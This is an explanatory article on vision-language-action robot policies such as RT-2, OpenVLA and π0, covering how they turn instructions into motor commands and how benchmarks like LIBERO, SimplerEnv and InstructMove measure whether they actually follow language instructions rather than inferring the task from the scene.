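# Language instruction following in vision-language-action robot policies: how it is measured and why it is fragile

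## What is a vision-language-action policy, and what counts as following an instruction?

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a robot controller that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs motor commands. Researchers make one by taking a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that is trained on images and text and answers in text, and training it further on recordings of robots at work. They hope that what the VLM has learned about objects and words will carry over to physical tasks. The approach dates from 2023 and has grown quickly. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works on VLA policies and closely related systems. All of these policies accept an instruction as input, but in many of them the instruction determines less of what the robot does than one would expect.

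The first VLA policy was RT-2, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2023. Its immediate predecessor at Google, PaLM-E, could write out a step such as "move the blue block to the left", but a second, smaller model had to turn that step into movement. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown et al., 2023) dropped the second model and trained the VLM to output robot actions directly as text. Each action is a string of eight integers: a flag for ending the episode, three displacements of the gripper, three rotations, and how far the gripper extends. For every quantity except the flag, the range is divided into 256 equal bins, and the integer is the bin's number. A training example has the same form as any other question about a picture. The input is a camera image with the question "what action should the robot take to", completed by the instruction, and the answer is the string of integers.

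*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), gives "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217" as a typical answer. Brohan and colleagues define the numbers as displacements from the gripper's current position, although Lee describes them as coordinates. The robot makes the small movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the model receives the same question again. A single task can take dozens of rounds.

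On tasks from its robot training data, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, an earlier and far smaller Google model, but it succeeded about twice as often with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. It could also move an apple to a printed number, although no robot demonstration had contained such a task. Brohan and colleagues report that web training added no physical skills beyond those in the robot data, but it did widen the range of sentences that the policy could connect to movements it already had. Instruction following is therefore a large part of the case for putting a VLM inside a robot.

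### From a sentence to a movement

OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, is a useful example because much later work builds on it. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a vision encoder that cuts the camera image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small network called the projector then maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. A tokenizer splits the instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model, Llama 2, processes the image vectors and instruction tokens as one sequence, with 256 vectors for the image and fewer than ten tokens for this instruction. The pretrained VLM inside a policy is called its backbone. At each step, OpenVLA receives only the current image and the instruction, and it has no memory of earlier steps (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025).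 The instruction can affect everything the model outputs, but the design does not guarantee that it will.

OpenVLA outputs seven action tokens per time step: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Like RT-2, it divides the range of each quantity into 256 bins. Llama's vocabulary had too few spare entries for the bins, so the OpenVLA team overwrote the 256 least-used tokens. The model is trained with ordinary next-token prediction, with the loss computed only on the action tokens.

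Binning suits slow, simple movements. For faster ones, most recent policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions produced in one step, and binning works poorly there. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a robot receives many commands a second, each is nearly identical to the last, so a network can get a low training error by copying the previous token. In a toy problem, a small network had to draw a smooth curve through four points. As the same kind of curve was sampled more finely, from 25 steps up to 800, the error rose until the network just repeated its first value. FAST therefore compresses the chunk before turning it into tokens. A discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG images, rewrites each dimension of the movement as a sum of slow and fast waves. Rounding removes the negligible waves, and a second compression step packs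 the rest into a few tokens. The resulting policy, π0-FAST, matched the original π0 with up to five times less training time.

The original π0 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) produces continuous motions rather than action tokens of this kind. It combines a three-billion-parameter VLM backbone with an action expert, a smaller network of 300 million parameters that generates the motions. Given "put the bowl on the plate", the backbone processes the sentence and two or three camera images. The action expert takes in the robot's joint angles and the backbone's internal activations, then outputs a chunk of 50 actions, or one second of movement at 50 commands a second. The sentence can affect the motion only through the backbone's activations.

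The action expert generates its chunk by flow matching, a technique that *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) also documents for images, video and audio. In training, a demonstrated chunk A and random noise ε are mixed as τA + (1 − τ)ε, where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean chunk). The network learns to predict, from this mixture and the robot's observations, the direction from the noise towards the demonstrated actions. When the robot runs, the network starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted direction in ten small steps to produce a usable movement. Flow matching has an advantage over predicting a single best value when demonstrations differ. If people passed an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, an average of the two would hit it, whereas flow matching can produce a path on either side.

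Physical Intelligence kept this design in π0.5, its successor to π0. According to Kadam and Parsa, π0.5 also writes out a short subtask in text before it acts. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), a model for humanoid robots, separates the VLM further from the motion network. The VLM runs ten times a second and passes features from a middle layer to the motion network, which produces chunks of 16 actions in four flow-matching steps. NVIDIA kept the language part of the VLM frozen throughout robot training as a precaution, since such training can damage a backbone.

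Two more designs recur in the experiments on instruction following. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) introduces OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that predicts a chunk of continuous actions in a single pass by plain regression. World-action models usually start from a video generator instead of a VLM and learn to predict future camera frames along with the actions.

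### Learning by imitation

Nearly all of these policies learn first by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images, joint positions and commands. Each recording, together with a sentence describing the task, is one demonstration. Training adjusts the network so that, for a recorded observation o and sentence ℓ, its output π(o, ℓ) is as close as possible to the action a that the person took. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, minimises the average of L(π(o, ℓ), a) over every step of every demonstration, where L is some measure of the error between the two actions. Because L compares only actions, a policy that ignores the sentence can score as well as one that uses it when the image alone is enough to predict what the person did.

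After the VLM has been trained on web data, developers usually train it on robot data in two rounds. The first, pretraining, covers many tasks and often many robots. OpenVLA was pretrained on 970,000 demonstrations pooled from many laboratories. For π0, Black and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of their own recordings, from seven robot set-ups and 68 tasks, plus a large public collection. The second round, fine-tuning, uses a narrower set of demonstrations for the robot and tasks at hand. Black and colleagues say they use both rounds because carefully selected recordings contain few mistakes for the policy to learn to recover from, while the broad data is too uneven for it to learn efficient movement.

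Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA, which had been pretrained on about a million demonstrations, on sets of only 500. Each set covered ten tasks and was used to train a separate policy. They report an average success rate of 97.1%, meaning the share of trials in which the robot reaches the task's end condition. Each policy was tested on the same tasks it had been fine-tuned on.

### The test beds

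Those tasks come from LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that VLA papers report most often. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study how robots learn tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones. It has 130 tasks for a single robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations of each. The simulator decides success by checking a list of conditions, for instance that the top drawer is open and the bowl is in it. VLA papers generally use four of its suites, with ten tasks each.

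| Suite | What differs between its ten tasks | Does the scene alone identify the task? |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Where things stand; the job is always to put one of two identical bowls on a plate | Yes, from the layout |
| LIBERO-Object | Which object the robot must pick up and place | Yes, from the objects present |
| LIBERO-Goal | Only the goal; objects and layout stay the same | No |
| LIBERO-Long | Longer tasks in varied scenes | In most cases |

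The last column matters most for instruction following. In most of these suites, each scene goes with one task, so a policy can tell from the image what the robot should do. Starting positions vary too little to change this much. In the example scene that Liu and colleagues print, the bowl starts within a five-centimetre square. A policy with no text input could in principle score 100% on LIBERO-Spatial. On LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene, a policy that always carried out the same task would succeed about one time in ten.

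Even on LIBERO-Goal, a policy can treat the ten familiar sentences as ten labels, without connecting the word "bowl" to any bowl. Liu and colleagues saw this with small networks that predate VLA policies. They replaced each task description in LIBERO-Long with an identifier such as "Task 5" and found no statistically significant difference in performance. They attributed this to the networks using the sentences only to tell tasks apart.

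Kadam and Parsa describe three other simulated test beds that come up repeatedly. SimplerEnv (also written SIMPLER) reproduces two real robot set-ups closely enough that its results correlate strongly with those on the physical robots. RoboCasa has 100 household kitchen tasks. RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 tasks for two-armed robots and varies the clutter, lighting, background, table height and language.

### What following an instruction means

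Suppose a table holds a bowl, a plate and a small cabinet, and a robot told to "put the bowl on the plate" does so. Its policy may have acted on the instruction, or it may have put the bowl there because every demonstration with this table ended that way, in which case it would have done the same given any other instruction, or none. Repeating the trial cannot distinguish these two policies, because both succeed every time. Changing the instruction to "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it" does distinguish them, because the first policy goes to the drawer and the second puts the bowl on the plate again.

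A policy follows instructions in a scene if the instruction determines what the robot does there. Changing the instruction to another valid one, with everything else held the same, should change the robot's behaviour to match. A single trial cannot show this because it contains only one instruction.

An instruction is valid only if the scene allows the task and the robot has the skill for it. RT-2 acquired no motions beyond its demonstrations, so a request for an unpractised movement would have tested its dexterity much more than its use of language. The robot's behaviour must also correspond to the instruction. A robot that freezes or wanders when the sentence changes is sensitive to the text but isn't following it. A robot that reaches for the correct drawer and fumbles the handle has followed the instruction up to that point, though the trial counts as a failure.

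The instruction may also matter only briefly. In one of Kim and colleagues' tasks, a two-armed robot scoops a named ingredient into a bowl. Picking up the spoon is the same whatever the ingredient, and the instruction becomes critical only when the robot must choose what to scoop. A policy can therefore look competent for most of the trajectory whether or not it uses the instruction. Kim and colleagues found that policies on this robot could rely on incidental visual cues instead, and follow instructions poorly as a result.

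OpenVLA compares two candidate VLM backbones, LLaVA and IDEFICS-1, after fine-tuning both on the same kind of robot data. They performed about equally well with a single object in the scene, where the robot had little need for the instruction. When there were several objects and the robot had to handle the one named in the instruction, LLaVA's success rate was 35 percentage points higher, averaged over five tasks.

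## Why does a high success rate not show that the instruction was followed?

Researchers can measure how much a success rate depends on the instruction by removing the instruction and rerunning the benchmark. For this blank-instruction test, some teams train a policy without any text. Others take a policy trained with instructions and leave the text empty only during testing.

### Policies that never receive an instruction

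Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained one policy design twice, once in the usual way and once with every instruction masked. The design joins Qwen3-VL, a VLM with four billion parameters, to an action expert like the one in GR00T. In their first test, on 24 RoboCasa tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot with 50 trials each, the version with instructions succeeded in 47.8% of trials and the version without them in 44.6%. With 1,200 trials per version, chance alone could produce a gap of that size. Two other policies with the same VLM, which received instructions but produce their actions differently, scored 39.0% and 43.9%, below the version without instructions.

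Lian and colleagues put this down to how closely the test scenes and tasks resemble those in training.

They then repeated the comparison on LIBERO, training on all four suites together. The policy that never received any text succeeded 90.2% of the time on Spatial (97.8% with instructions), 99.6% on Object (98.8%) and 86.0% on Long (92.0%), but only 9.8% on Goal (97.4%). Its average across the four suites was 71.4%.

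Goal behaves differently because its ten tasks share one scene. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, write the reason as an equation:

p(a | o, s) = Σ_κ p(a | o, s, κ) · p(κ | o, s)

Here a is the action, o the camera images, s the robot's state and κ the task. A policy without text can learn only the left-hand side, which is a mixture of the actions for every task that fits the scene, weighted by each task's probability given the image. In LIBERO-Spatial, one task has nearly all the weight. In LIBERO-Goal, each of the ten tasks has about a tenth of the weight, so the policy in effect picks a task at random and succeeds about one time in ten.

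Chen and colleagues tested this with their own non-VLA policy, CoRP, which contains no VLM and has 48.9 million parameters, compared with OpenVLA's seven billion. With instructions, it averages 97.0% on LIBERO, level with π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, so a score in that range doesn't require a VLM's knowledge of language. When they trained it without language, success fell from 95.8% to 9.2% on the Goal suite, but by no more than 11.2 points on any other suite.

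On RoboTwin 2.0, removing language raised CoRP's success rate slightly, from 75.8% to 78.5% in the plain setting and from 73.4% to 76.1% in the setting with randomised clutter and lighting. The gain may be due to chance, because each version was trained only once. CoRP contains a small classifier that predicts the task from the first camera images. Without any text, the classifier identified the task correctly more than 99.9% of the time on RoboTwin and 8.6% of the time on LIBERO-Goal.

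A 97% score on LIBERO-Goal is therefore good evidence that the text helps select the task, at least among the ten sentences the policy was trained on, but 99% on LIBERO-Object is no evidence either way.

### Instructions withheld from a finished policy

Training a policy without text shows how well it can do on a benchmark without instructions. A policy trained normally might still use every instruction it receives, even where the image would have been enough. To test whether particular policies depend on the instruction, researchers withhold it at test time. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Vision Overrides Language* with the published LIBERO versions of three policies. Average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. The table compares these results with those of the policy trained without instructions.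 Each cell gives the success rate without the instruction, followed by the normal rate in brackets.

| Policy | Tested by | Instruction absent from | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL policy | Lian and colleagues | Training and test | 90.2 (97.8) | 99.6 (98.8) | 9.8 (97.4) | 86.0 (92.0) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fang and colleagues | Test only | 83.2 (97.6) | 98.2 (98.4) | 10.0 (97.9) | 85.0 (94.5) |
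| π0.5 | Fang and colleagues | Test only | 68.2 (98.8) | 56.6 (98.2) | 10.2 (98.0) | 71.6 (92.4) |
| π0 | Fang and colleagues | Test only | 28.0 (96.8) | 26.8 (98.8) | 3.4 (95.8) | 15.6 (85.2) |

In every column, OpenVLA-OFT comes close to the policy that never had instructions. Removing the instruction lowers its success on Object by 0.2 points. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already found in *LIBERO-Plus* that a blank instruction left its success on that suite largely unchanged. When they replaced all the camera images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero in the policies they tried. They also report that blank instructions hurt OpenVLA-OFT significantly only on the Long suite. That is hard to reconcile with the 10.0% success that Fang and colleagues measured without instructions on Goal, where the image cannot identify the task. The other Goal results agree with Fang and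 colleagues.

π0 looks like the opposite case. One might conclude from its 18.5% that it depends on its instructions far more than OpenVLA-OFT does. It may, but an empty prompt is itself unfamiliar input. In training, every image came with a sentence, so the action expert may never have received activations like those that an empty prompt produces. The Goal column suggests that something of this kind happens. A robot that competently carried out any one of the ten tasks, whichever it was, would succeed about 10% of the time. π0 manages 3.4%, so in many trials it probably completes none of them.

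A low score on this test can therefore come from missing information, disruption by strange input, or both. A high score is easier to interpret, because the robot did the right task without text that could identify it. Fang and colleagues draw a similar distinction in designing a repair method that needs a vision-only policy. They treat a VLA policy with its text removed as an approximation of one, and train a separate model without language to get what they call a "cleaner vision-only prior".

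Comparisons between the table's rows also need care because the policies cover different numbers of tasks. Each OpenVLA-OFT policy covers a single suite, so an empty prompt leaves it with ten tasks to choose from, whereas the published π0 and π0.5 checkpoints cover all four suites. The choice of tasks and prompts probably also matters. *VoLo* (2026) reports 30.0% for π0.5 on LIBERO with an empty prompt, well below the 51.7% reported by Fang and colleagues. *VoLo* describes its 30.0% as about the same as the policy's success with prompts, and concludes that the checkpoint no longer conditions on language at all.

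A success rate also leaves out what the robot does in failed trials. Fang and colleagues recorded where π0.5 closed its gripper in 50 trials on LIBERO scenes. Even with no instruction, most grasps were around the object from the task it had been trained on in that scene.

### Nonsense in place of the instruction

A tester can also replace the instruction with nonsense instead of deleting it. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a policy strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and "xxx" in a scene where it had learned to put salad dressing in a basket. The robot made almost the same movement as before and moved toward the salad dressing. However, this is a single task, and one that a policy can identify from the objects on the table without using the instruction.

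Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran a much larger test on two VLA policies, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. Within each comparison, they kept the starting scene fixed and changed only the text. In the random-noun condition, they replaced the words for objects with nouns from a list of 99, so "put the bowl on the plate" might become "put the volcano on the umbrella". In the random-sentence condition, they replaced the whole instruction with one of ten filled-in templates, such as "Find the rusty umbrella and bring it to the volcano." They counted a trial as a success if the robot completed the original task.

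Each cell below gives the success rate in per cent with the original instruction, with random nouns, and with a random sentence.

| Benchmark | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.8 / 99.0 / 66.4 | 97.7 / 96.6 / 53.2 | 98.2 / 73.6 / 37.4 | 98.5 / 90.4 / 75.2 |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.2 / 96.6 / 64.9 | 98.5 / 94.4 / 52.8 | 100.0 / 92.6 / 87.0 | 99.6 / 83.4 / 49.2 |
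| LIBERO-Goal | 98.0 / 81.5 / 11.7 | 97.5 / 75.2 / 4.0 | 97.0 / 49.0 / 4.8 | 97.2 / 61.4 / 12.0 |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4 / 94.2 / 78.6 | 94.4 / 87.4 / 59.6 | 95.2 / 82.2 / 47.6 | 98.5 / 89.6 / 79.8 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, plain | 72.8 / 60.3 / 48.9 | 69.5 / 58.2 / 48.4 | 91.9 / 81.6 / 51.0 | 92.9 / 82.6 / 59.6 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised | 71.3 / 56.1 / 47.0 | 67.4 / 48.9 / 42.1 | 91.8 / 76.6 / 38.8 | 91.6 / 76.4 / 48.6 |

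On Spatial, Object and Long, random nouns lowered the two VLA policies' success rates by at most seven points. On Goal, they lowered them by 16.5 and 22.3 points, but success stayed at 75% or above even though the image cannot identify the task in that suite. The remaining words probably explain this. Jiang and colleagues replaced only words on a list of 45 household objects, and "stove" isn't on it. "Turn on the stove" is therefore unchanged, and "put the bowl on the stove" keeps its verb and destination. A policy that uses the ten familiar sentences as labels can still tell many of them apart after the nouns are replaced.

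The list also omits ketchup, milk and soup, which appear in LIBERO-Object. In those tasks the robot still received the name of the object to pick up and lost only the word "basket", so the small effect of random nouns on that suite is weaker evidence than it looks. On RoboTwin, where Jiang and colleagues replaced every object expression, the two VLA policies lost between 11 and 19 points.

Replacing the instruction with a random sentence removes all of its content. On Goal, this lowers the success rates of all four policies to between 4% and 12%, about what most policies score with blank instructions. On the other suites, π0.5 scores 66.4%, 64.9% and 78.6% with a random sentence, while Fang and colleagues measured 68.2%, 56.6% and 71.6% with no text. The two teams' results are within nine points of each other on every suite, even though they removed the meaning in different ways. So outside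 Goal, π0.5 does the expected task in well over half of its trials without any useful instruction.

The failed trials are harder to interpret. If a random sentence lowers the success rate, that proves the text affects the robot's actions, because nothing else differs between the two conditions. This counts against the conclusion in *VoLo* that π0.5 has stopped conditioning on language, at least for the checkpoint that Jiang and colleagues used. But the lower success rate does not prove that the meaning of an instruction selects the action. A trial counts as a failure whether the robot stands still because the request makes no sense or moves to the right bowl and knocks it over. A perfectly obedient robot would therefore score about zero in this condition, but so would one whose actions were disrupted by any odd sentence.

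Disruption may account for much of the drop. On RoboTwin, random sentences lowered every policy's success rate by at least 21 points. Yet CoRP's classifier could identify nearly every RoboTwin task from the first images, and CoRP did slightly better when trained without language. The policies in Jiang and colleagues' test therefore didn't fail for lack of information about the task. More likely, they had learned to act on images paired with a certain kind of sentence, and performed worse when given another kind.

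Translation has a similar effect. Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, translated LIBERO's instructions into ten languages, and success dropped by 30–50% although the meaning stayed the same. Only a test with a different valid instruction for the same scene can show whether a policy follows the instruction or is just disrupted when the text changes.

### The disagreement over SimplerEnv

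The third experiment by Lian and colleagues had a very different result. They trained their two versions on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two collections of recordings from real robots, and tested them in the simulator SimplerEnv on four tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. The version with instructions succeeded in 55.2% of trials, and the version without them succeeded in almost none.

This is surprising, because each scene seems to show which task it is. *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026) notes that each of the four tasks has a single instruction template. According to *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026), the tabletop scenes in this part of SimplerEnv share one set-up and differ only in the object to move and its destination. Someone who knew the four tasks could name the right one from a photograph. There is also a contrary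 report. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) for the observation that robots can often complete the standard SimplerEnv tasks without language instructions.

SimplerEnv supplies no demonstrations of its own, as *VLA-JEPA* (2026) points out, so policies usually learn from real camera images and are then tested on simulated ones. The unfamiliar visuals may contribute to the failure, but they cannot fully explain it, because the version with instructions faced the same simulated images and succeeded more than half the time.

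Lian and colleagues suggest that a vision-only policy learns to connect incidental features of the training scenes, such as lighting or background, with particular actions. Those features change in the simulator, which could hurt the policy's performance. A policy that has learned to use the instruction "put carrot on plate" can still identify the task, because the wording stays the same.

The range of tasks in training may matter as much. On LIBERO, the vision-only policy had to distinguish only the forty tasks on which it would be tested. BridgeData V2 is far broader, and Watts and Cui assembled a pool of 228 tasks from its demonstrations. In the equation above, a scene with a carrot and a plate may be compatible with many of the recorded tasks, which would spread the weight across tasks that SimplerEnv does not count as successes. The training error fits this account. The action loss that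 Lian and colleagues report is about 60% higher without instructions (0.13) than with them (0.08), although they call the two comparable. On this data, the instructions seem to have carried information that the images lacked.

Nobody has yet separated these explanations. Knowing how often the vision-only robot picked up anything would help. If it grasped the carrot but put it in the wrong place, the missing task information would explain the failure, whereas aimless movement would suggest that the visuals caused it.

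The two reports can both be true if they tested different kinds of policy. Lian and colleagues tested a policy that had been trained without language. A policy trained with instructions and then tested without them might keep enough skill to finish many of the same tasks, as OpenVLA-OFT does on LIBERO.

Lian and colleagues call the near-zero score the key evidence that policies take a vision shortcut, inferring the task from the scene instead of the instruction. Their RoboCasa and LIBERO results support that claim better. If the ordinary policy relied on the image alone, it should have failed on SimplerEnv as badly as the version without text, but it did not.

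On SimplerEnv, a policy can be sensitive to an instruction's wording without being guided by its meaning. Watts and Cui gave π0 the instruction "purple eggplant goes on the sponge", and it succeeded 69% of the time. When they dropped the word "purple", which changed neither the task nor the scene, success fell to 8%.

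## How is instruction following measured on its own?

A success rate counts picking up the wrong bowl and dropping the right one as the same failure. To separate the two, researchers also record which object the robot went for. They disagree about what counts as going for an object, and the definition they choose can change the result a good deal.

### Touching the named object

Fang and colleagues go by touch. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, keeps LIBERO's scenes but gives the robot a counterfactual instruction, meaning a feasible instruction other than the one that the policy learned in that scene. The grounding rate is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, whether or not the robot completes the task. Fang and colleagues compute both the grounding rate and the success rate twice. The "faithful" figures refer to the task in the instruction, and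 the "biased" figures to the task that the policy learned in that scene, which the robot may carry out from habit. These are the averages for π0.5 over the benchmark's four suites:

| Task | Robot touches the object | Robot completes the task |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed task (faithful) | 30.8% | 13.2% |
| Habitual task (biased) | 65.6% | 60.9% |

In about 69 of every 100 trials, the robot never touches the named object. In about 18 more, it touches the object but does not complete the task. The success rate alone would show about 87 failures without showing that most involve the choice of object. Handling also contributes to the failures, since the robot completes the instructed task less than half the time after touching the named object, but nearly always completes the habitual task after touching the habitual object.

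Some of those 18 trials may have little to do with clumsiness, because any touch counts as contact. The gripper may brush the named object on its way to the habitual one, or pick up one and then the other. The same trial can therefore count as both faithful and biased contact. In LIBERO-CF's spatial suite, π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of trials and the habitual object in 37.1%. These add up to 108%, so the robot touched both in at least 8% of trials.

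Other teams have stricter rules. In *Veo-Act* (2026), the robot must reach the named object before any wrong one, and correcting a mistake afterwards does not count. *ManipScope* (2026) bases the score on the first object the gripper touches with at least 0.1 newtons of force, although an accidental bump can still decide the result. It also gives partial credit, so a robot that picks a large red object when asked for a small red one gets credit for colour but not for size.

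Jiang and colleagues count committed approaches and attempts instead of touches. Each trial then normally counts toward only one object, and in all of their comparisons the shares for the newly named object and the original one add up to less than 100%. The drawback is that someone has to decide when an approach is committed.

Fang and colleagues also sort their real-robot trials by the object the robot tried to pick up. π0.5 succeeded in one of ten trials when told to take the left of three cups, and in two of ten when told to pick up the Pringles. The success rates are nearly the same, but the failures have different causes. The robot went for the left cup only twice, and in the other eight trials it took the middle cup, its habitual target. It went for the Pringles eight times but failed to pick them up in six of those trials.

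None of these object scores can detect a mistake about the destination. If the instruction changes from "put the bowl on the plate" to "put the bowl on the stove", the object is still the bowl, and a robot that carries it to the plate gets a full score.

### Coming close to it

In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a more lenient criterion, counting a trial as "intention correct" if the gripper comes within a small radius of the right object at any moment. They also record whether the robot grasps that object and whether it completes the task. Their test suite, INT-ACT, extends SimplerEnv from four tasks to 50 by adding unfamiliar objects, more complicated instructions and distracting objects. They ran each task from 24 starting configurations, with three random seeds for each.

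Averaged over the suite, a version of π0 fine-tuned on BridgeData V2 had the correct intention in 84.5% of trials, grasped the object in 54.4% and completed the task in 30.4%. The other policies showed similar gaps. Fang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the VLM gives a policy good intentions, but the policy cannot reliably carry them out. π0 usually approached the right object even when the objects were unfamiliar. However, a policy's grasp rate for the same object could change by up to 40% when only the destination changed, even though the grasp should be identical.

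The handling problem is clear, but the high intention scores are weaker evidence of language understanding than they look. SimplerEnv's original scenes contain only the object to move and its destination, so a robot that ignores the instruction and approaches whatever it can pick up will usually approach the right object. The fine-tuned π0 scored 99.0% on intention in these scenes. The hardest category adds distractors and replaces the object's name with a description that requires common sense, such as "rabbit's favorite vegetables" for a carrot, and π0's intention score there fell to 38.9%.

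For two such case studies, they also report a wrong-object attempt rate, the share of trials in which the robot moves an object other than the one it should pick up. In the carrot task, the rate stayed near zero when they added only distractors or only the indirect description. It rose sharply when they combined that description with a toy rabbit on the table. A high intention score is therefore informative only if the scene contains other objects that the robot might plausibly choose.

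Closeness can also mislead when each object tends to appear in the same places. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) instructed SmolVLA, a small VLA policy, to pick up one of five objects by name. They report how often the robot ends the trial holding the named object, how often it grasps anything, and how often the gripper finishes within five centimetres of the named object.

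In one experiment, each object appeared in only three of five table regions during training. When tested on these familiar pairings of object and region, the gripper finished near the named object in 100% of trials and grasped it in 44%. The researchers then placed each object in the two regions where it had not appeared during training. The gripper finished near the named object in only 2% of trials and never grasped it, though it grasped another object in 31%. The policy had evidently learned particular combinations of name and place. Testing only the familiar pairings would have made its target selection look perfect.

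The share of trials in which the robot grasps any object is a useful check on motor skill. When Emukpere and colleagues trained and tested SmolVLA with objects placed anywhere on the table, it grasped something in 12% of trials and the named object in 2%. If it had picked among the five objects at random, about the same fraction of its grasps would have been of the named one. The policy therefore failed to choose the right object, and in most trials it also failed to grasp anything.

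### Scoring by stages and by eye

Longer tasks involve several choices, and a single score for the whole trial combines them. *RoboFollow* (2026) therefore divides a task into stages and gives each stage an intent score for choosing the right object, relation or movement, and an execution score for carrying out that choice. A final stage, worth 20% of the total, requires the robot to take no unrelated actions after finishing the task.

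A robot can also end a trial successfully after making a mistake along the way. For example, a robot told to shake a bottle three times can shake it too few times and still leave it in the requested position, so *RoboInF* (2026) checks the shaking and the final position separately.

Real robots have no simulator to log every contact, so people usually watch and judge whether the robot followed the instruction. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence count a policy as following language if its actions attempt the task it was given. They report this follow rate separately from task performance. In one test, a robot clears a table of 12 objects, following commands about what to pick up, and earns a point for each object it puts in the correct container. OpenVLA-OFT followed the commands well but had the lowest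 overall performance of the policies compared. π0-FAST also followed them well but took twice as long as the team's own method.

The company's earlier report, *π0.5* (2025), shows why the separate score is useful. Removing web data from training made no statistically significant difference to performance on household tasks, but it made the robot significantly worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of objects. Anyone who measured only performance on household tasks would have concluded that the web data was unnecessary.

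A follow rate depends on what the observer accepts as an attempt, so figures from two laboratories may not be comparable. An observer who knows which policy is running may also judge some policies more generously than others.

### Making the instruction indispensable

All of these measures work best when the scene does not reveal the task. Suppose a scene allows k tasks, a tester requests each equally often, and the robot can complete only one per trial. A policy that ignores language carries out task i with the same probability qᵢ whatever the instruction. Its average success rate is then at most (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ)/k, which cannot exceed 1/k because the probabilities add up to no more than 1.

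*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) builds a benchmark on this limit by adding 59 tasks to existing LIBERO scenes. *LA4VLA* (2026) applies the same idea to real-robot tasks, in which the robot must press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three shelf positions, or put a drink in one of nine grid cells. Without the instruction, a robot can average at most 25%, 33% and 11% success on these tasks.

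The limit applies to the average over tasks. A robot that always presses the same button scores 100% when told to press that button, so testers must request every task. The limit also depends on the robot completing only one task per trial. In LIBERO, a robot can finish one task and move on to another, so *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) counts a success only if the robot completes the intended task first. Grounding rates have no such limit, because a robot that touches every object on the table scores 100% without any instruction.

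A policy can still score above 1/k by treating sentences it saw in training as labels, so Hou and Zhao keep 43 of their 59 new tasks out of training.

### InstructMove

In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to scenes built for the purpose. Every scene must offer at least two goals that look plausible and are physically possible, and only one of them may match the instruction. The distractors are chosen to suit the kind of wording under test. There are four families of task:

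- **Category.** The robot must pick up an object of a named kind from among six objects of different kinds.
- **Attribute.** It must pick out one of three objects of the same kind by colour, size, shape or material.
- **Spatial relation.** It must choose between two objects of the same kind by their position relative to a third object, for instance "left of" or "behind".
- **Pick and place.** Both the object and the destination have plausible alternatives.

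For the first three families, a trial earns half a point if the gripper comes within a set distance of the right object ("reaching" it) and another half if the robot lifts it. Pick-and-place trials earn a quarter of a point each for reaching the object, lifting it, reaching the right destination and placing the object there.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned four policies on 100 simulated demonstrations per task, then tested each on 100 new trials per task. Motus is a world-action model and the other three are VLA policies. The table gives the percentage of trials that passed each stage, in order.

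| Policy | Category | Attribute | Spatial relation | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 34 / 4 | 44 / 5 | 36 / 2 | 64 / 7 / 5 / 3 |
| π0.5 | 82 / 57 | 81 / 62 | 46 / 15 | 88 / 48 / 37 / 36 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 76 / 17 | 76 / 7 | 50 / 1 | 60 / 6 / 5 / 5 |
| Motus | 41 / 10 | 69 / 17 | 51 / 2 | 57 / 2 / 2 / 1 |

GR00T N1.7 is good at finding the right object but poor at lifting it, and its combined score for attributes is 0.41. A policy that reached and lifted the right object in 41% of trials would get the same score, even though it would be much worse at choosing objects and much better at handling them. Separate scores for each stage are therefore more informative than their average.

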